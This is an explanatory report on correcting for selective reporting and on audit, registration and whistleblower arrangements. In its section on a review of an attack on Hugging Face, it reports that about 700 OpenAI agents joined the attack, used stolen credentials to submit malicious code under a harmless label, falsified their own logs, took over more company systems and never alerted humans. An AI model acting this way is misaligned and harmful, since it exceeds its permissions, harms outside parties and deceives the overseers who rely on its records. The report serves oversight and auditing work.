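Selection models, which Larry Hedges helped to develop, estimate how much a study's result affects its chance of publication. They rest on this relationship:

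share of published studies with a result = share of all studies with it × its chance of publication / average chance of publication.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies of treatments that don't work. About 50 will have statistically significant results by chance. If journals publish all 50 and a tenth of the other 950, readers will see 145 studies, and about a third will look successful. Someone who knew the journals' policy could correct this by counting each unsuccessful study ten times.

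In practice, researchers have to estimate the policy from the results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) shows how to do this by comparing studies of different sizes or by repeating published experiments. Without selection, a repeat should give a larger result than the original as often as a smaller one.

Andrews and Kasy applied this method to 18 economics experiments that other researchers had repeated. They estimated that a result that wasn't statistically significant was only 2.9% as likely to appear as a significant one. That figure partly reflects how the experiments were chosen, since the people who repeated them had picked each paper's most important significant finding. Correction raised the number of experiments whose 95% interval included zero, meaning that there might be no effect, from 2 to 12. In psychology, the number rose from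 11 to 45 of 73.

The size of the correction varies widely between fields. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) examined more than 68,000 analyses that each combined several studies. In economics, correction reduced the median probability that an effect existed from 99.9% to 29.7%. In medicine, it fell from 38.0% to 29.7%.

These methods need many results. Andrews and Kasy had about 1,000 estimates, from 37 studies, of the effect of minimum wages on employment. Their tests of the funnel's shape suggested that some results were missing but couldn't rule out chance.

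A company can also avoid detection by biasing all its studies in the same direction. If it always compares its drug with a weak competitor, the whole funnel plot shifts sideways but stays symmetrical.

### Side effects that stand out

Without a count of the people who took each drug, regulators look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of its reports. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis. In this imaginary example, a database contains 101,000 reports:

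| | Liver failure | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 10 (a) | 990 (b) |
| All other drugs | 1,000 (c) | 99,000 (d) |

A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc.

Here it equals 1, so liver failure is no more prominent among the reports on drug X than among those on other drugs. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the 95% interval as

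exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)].

For drug X, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.9. Analysts usually look further into a drug when the whole interval is above 1, though the rhabdomyolysis study also required more than 100 reports of the side effect.

The ratio can stay the same even when most side effects go unreported. If doctors report only a tenth of drug X's side effects, a and b shrink by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. The same is true if they report only a tenth of liver failures for every drug, because a and c shrink by the same factor. The method fails when people report liver failure from drug X unusually often or rarely.

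Lawyers' advertising can have this effect. If it brings in 40 more reports of liver failure on drug X, the ratio rises from 1 to 5, with an interval of 3.7 to 6.7. A manufacturer can also lower the ratio. If those 50 liver failures reflected a real risk, the company could bring the ratio back to 1 by submitting 4,000 true reports of headaches and rashes.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that these ratios can't establish whether a drug caused the harm, how common the harm is, or which drug is safest. It cites a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated their findings.

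### AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents also lack a count of users, so disproportionality analysis is an obvious method to try. It could show, for example, that self-harm makes up an unusually large share of one chatbot's incidents. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes related tests for deciding whether individual complaints about an AI system point to a systemic harm. Analysts can rerun at least one of these tests as each report arrives without raising too many false alarms.

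But there are few large AI developers to compare, and if all their chatbots handle self-harm equally badly, every ratio will be close to 1. Publicity also affects which incidents are reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that its counts depended on who publishes, with one independent research site supplying the largest block of records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies' own figures also reflect how much each one spends on detection.

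Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts, because companies testing them in California must report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the news. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers also used each count to judge whether the risk was growing, stable or under control, and the two judgements agreed in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance. The database also covers some incidents outside California, but that is unlikely to explain such a poor match.

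Capture-recapture has a similar problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on three incident collections that rely on news reports, with 1,200, 1,478 and 7,027 entries. A widely covered incident will probably appear in all three, and one that no journalist hears about will appear in none, so an estimate based on their overlap would be too low. Researchers also tend to discard the overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the same three sources into a list of 1,331 incidents involving children and excluded duplicates. Excluding duplicates is sensible for counting known incidents, but estimating the unknown ones requires them.

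A developer's internal list would be a much better match for a news-based list. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would share such lists. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that they haven't done so in eight years, partly because people suing a company could obtain its written record of harms.

For now, researchers mostly use the databases to set a minimum for the number of harms. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, compared with their estimate of 4 million bad conversations. Some entries described many cases at once, so the 12 represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 harms. One entry was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, so even the minimum depended partly on a developer. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the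 researchers concluded that the public data couldn't show a trend.

### A complete list of tests

These corrections are no better suited to AI evaluations. Selection models need many comparable results, but a developer publishes only a few for each AI model, often without margins of error, and soon replaces the model. Correcting for a developer's choice of its best version requires knowing how many versions it tried.

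Testers can estimate how likely they are to meet a new type of failure. The simplest method, Good–Turing, divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of test sessions. If 12 types each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the next session has about a 1.2% chance of revealing a new one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on this chance, and testers can check the limit after every session. In simulations, the limit held at least 95% of the time. But a developer could reduce the Good–Turing estimate to zero by deleting the sessions with those 12 failures from its log.

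A complete list of the tests a developer ran is more useful than any of these corrections, because an auditor can use it to check the missing results instead of guessing them. In the first example, the auditor could pick 50 of the 300 unreported tests at random and ask for their results. If 5 of the 50 had failed, the best estimate of the overall failure rate would be 4.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 7.9%. This would narrow the range from 30 percentage points to less than 6, and the auditor wouldn't have to assume anything about why the developer withheld the results.

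The FDA has a list of antidepressant trials, so researchers could identify the unpublished ones without inferring them from the shape of a funnel plot.

A list of tests has to be made before the results are known, or the developer can leave out tests that went badly. No similar list can exist for incidents in ordinary use, because nobody plans them.

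## Which arrangements make reports more truthful?

A complete list of tests shows outsiders which results are missing, but someone still has to check the results that a company reports. Companies often hire auditors to do this, but an auditor who depends on a company for work may be no more truthful than the company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the others under the old one. The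 new system made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which factory.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on soot and dust, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters.

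Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one. The false reports therefore had more to do with how auditors got their work than with their dishonesty or incompetence.

The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Central payment might achieve much less without the repeat readings. A second technician can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the result with a fixed legal limit. But an AI auditor who concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its users has no such limit to compare against, and a second auditor can repeat the work only if the developer gives access again.

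### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration lists trials before anyone knows their results. In the United States, researchers enter a trial in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and name the main outcome they plan to measure.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

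Trial registration began in 2000, but other changes could have caused the fall in positive results. Researchers might have started comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, or drug companies might have become less involved. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither easily explained the fall. Journals' preference for positive results didn't explain it either, since The BMJ (2015) reported that 88% of the trials were published. Registration had the strongest link with the fall.

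That link is weaker evidence than it sounds. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so comparing registered trials with unregistered ones is almost the same as comparing new trials with old ones. Ordinary care for heart patients also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help. The best clue that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one, much as the published report of Study 329 did with paroxetine.

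Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period give mixed results. In a sample from medical specialty journals, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered trials did. The researchers suggested that companies may have registered the trials they expected to go well, which could make voluntary registration another form of selective reporting.

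US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials that had reached this deadline, sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and by the time of the study for 64%. Companies had about three times the odds of complying that universities and hospitals had, although companies had more money at stake in the results. They probably have more staff whose job is to deal with regulators.

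The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for reporting trial results late, but it hadn't fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues checked the registry, and it didn't send its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021. Even so, the researchers could use the registry to name the sponsors whose results were missing, which nobody could have done from journal articles alone.

AI developers have no equivalent registry. They run far too many tests to register each one, but they could register the tests they plan to use to decide whether to release a model. Readers could then see whether a system card had left one out.

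### Immunity for pilots

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same airport. That airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still collects them, along with reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

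A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes the pilot's name from the report and sends back a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later discovers the violation, it can put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who has the slip. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the past five years.

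Immunity gets regulators accounts of near misses that often only the crew knew about, but it doesn't give them a failure rate. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake they think a controller noticed than one nobody saw, and NASA warns readers not to use the number of reports to judge how common a problem is. No experiment has measured how many reports would be lost without it, although pilots' reluctance to report in 1975 suggests that immunity matters.

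A similar scheme could work for individual engineers at AI companies, who may fear for their jobs if they admit to having ignored a warning. It would do less for the companies themselves. A pilot mainly worries about losing a licence, which the regulator controls, but a company also worries about losing customers and investors or being sued, and a regulator can't promise that a report won't lead to these. California keeps developers' incident reports secret, which eases the worry about customers, but its law offers no immunity in return for a report.

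### Auditors for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check leading AI developers' safety claims using information that the public can't see. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the developer.

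Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all leading developers. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access to private information and let them rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet audit at levels 3 or 4, so by the proposal's standard, no current audit can rule out that a developer is hiding something important.

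The proposal leaves open who should pay auditors, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Disclosure alone would probably achieve little, since everyone in Gujarat knew that factories paid their auditors and the auditors still reported false readings.

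Brundage and colleagues also suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could redo a sample of audits, as the technicians in Gujarat did. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures, and a large auditing industry would bring those organisations more work.

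An alternative is to place assessors inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site. Assessors in the developer's offices can ask staff about an odd result the same day and study sensitive systems without the developer having to send copies elsewhere.

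Charnock and colleagues want assessors to examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its own AI agents, how it restricts them and how well its models follow human intentions. The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would have to explain any refusal of access, and could remove sensitive information from a report but not merely embarrassing findings. The assessors would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. If the developer ignored a serious concern, the assessors could take it to its board and, as the system matures, to the government.

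METR tried a small version of embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. This promise is easier to check than most because the assessors can say whether they were given access.

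Readers also need to know the terms on which an assessor worked. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card" covering who the assessors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, and only 3 gave details of how the developer selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores for comparison. Seven reports described the evaluators' access and resources, and none specified what would make the findings out of date.

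Laws, voluntary standards and company policies do little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 such documents and found that only 2 called for disclosure of evaluators' access and resources. An audit card wouldn't guarantee a good audit. A report can get full marks even if it states that nobody reviewed it, and readers still have to trust that the card is accurate.

### Six days at OpenAI

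The review of the Hugging Face attack was much more limited than either proposal. Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee, carried it out with two METR employees.

| | Proposed audits | Proposed embedded assessors | Review of the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Undecided, but auditors disclose their financial ties | The two sides agree in advance on terms that protect independence | OpenAI paid no fee but gave free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
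| Who sets the scope? | Auditors choose their methods and can widen the scope | At least three core areas, with freedom to follow up surprises | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Who sees raw data? | Auditors, with more access at higher levels | Assessors, with the same access as comparable employees | Reviewers saw records that OpenAI extracted for them |
| Who controls publication? | Auditors reach their own conclusions, and the public may get a shortened version | Assessors, subject to a narrow right to redact | Reviewers wrote the report, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public |

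OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records the reviewers saw dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards, their later takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. The reviewers also couldn't ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour, though METR had recently listed both among the questions such an investigation should answer. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, since the test included many impossible tasks, but the answer could move some of the blame away from the model.

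The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its reasoning, and received about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On a second two-day visit, the reviewers used a copy of the agents' message board to test how complete the transcripts were. In a random sample of messages, they found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. They looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written these messages and could find only three.

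OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It had told the reviewers that a complete set would take too long to assemble, and they had agreed to publish with a warning about the gap. After this second check, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the writers of six more.

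This works on the same principle as comparing two lists of incidents. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board, so the check wasn't fully independent, but OpenAI hadn't chosen the messages one by one. Once the reviewers could say how much was missing, OpenAI found a way to provide most of it.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. On the third visit, the reviewers learned that some agents had falsified their own records to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries of this kind. All the false entries found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers couldn't rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on an AI agent's logs may therefore have to worry about false data from the agent as well as from the developer.

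The review also gave the public a much better idea of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The reviewers found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, and only a handful in which one considered it.

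The main weakness in the reviewers' method was that three people couldn't read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself made up about 5% of the agents involved. It made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it.

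OpenAI limited the reviewers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. The reviewers paraphrased others. The published version begins with their statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a trade secret or an awkward finding. The statement is useful to them because the reviewers could have refused to make it.

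### Whether to accept limited access

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the reviewers back if it disliked what they wrote. In the commenter's view, OpenAI would then get the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that US air crash investigators have, and wanted the law to require it if necessary.

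The reviewers confirmed part of this in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. These worries affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. METR doesn't need OpenAI's money, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it could lose its access, and that risk might influence it as much as the risk of losing a client influenced a factory's auditor in Gujarat.

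Another commenter defended the review as much better than having only OpenAI's account. OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to give outsiders access, and if the reviewers had insisted on full access, the public might never have learned about the 700 agents or the falsified records. Developers also have some good reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an assessor with full access to a developer's secrets would be a tempting target.

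The disagreement is largely about whether accepting poor terms lets developers treat them as normal or leads to better ones. There is some evidence so far that it leads to better ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its published account for OpenAI's approval. Ten months later, the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack could describe the scope and terms of their work without permission. In October 2026, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. But OpenAI was under investigation by then and had other reasons to be more open, so the earlier reviews may not have led to the better terms.

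The reviewers were probably right to accept. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because they tested the records for completeness and described the limits of their access. It offers almost no evidence about how well OpenAI handled the incident, and OpenAI shouldn't get credit for its handling just because it hosted the reviewers.

### Researchers without an invitation

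Other researchers test AI models as ordinary customers, without asking the developer's permission. The developer has less influence over what they find, but it can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research. They also asked developers to promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing it, with an independent body deciding who qualifies.

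These researchers already have some legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for testing computer security in good faith. But companies can still sue, and it's unclear how far the policy covers tests for problems such as bias or dangerous medical advice, which aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, but warn against wording it so broadly that nobody is liable when research causes harm. The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic shows why the wording matters. Cathedral said it had followed research standards when it entered Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the programme's rules. A developer that decides what counts as good faith can withhold protection from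 the researchers whose findings it likes least, but if researchers decide for themselves, almost any intruder could claim to be doing research.

### Insiders

Employees know about tests left out of system cards and warnings that nobody passed on, but they can lose a lot by disclosing them. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the requirement and released most former employees from it.

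Companies need to keep some information secret, which can make a dismissal hard to judge from outside. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document about safety preparations, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised hadn't led to his dismissal. Without seeing the document, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI fired him to protect a secret or to punish him for his criticism, and other employees may keep quiet in either case.

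Some insiders resign instead. In October 2026, Digital Market Reports described the departure of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Few people were better placed than Robinson to know what those reports left out. Giving up such a job is also a sacrifice, which makes his criticism more believable. But readers can't tell from the word "broken" which of the reports to distrust, or why.

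California's SB 53 makes it safer for some employees to disclose specific safety concerns. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the Act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to their directors every quarter.

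SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected violations, but an AI model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking the law. SB 53's protections also use the same high threshold for catastrophe as its reporting rules. The staff who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board in June 2026 advised that the test could continue, so they probably didn't see a danger on that scale.

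SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to journalists or outside researchers. If the people who told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the German wiki were employees, the law didn't protect them.
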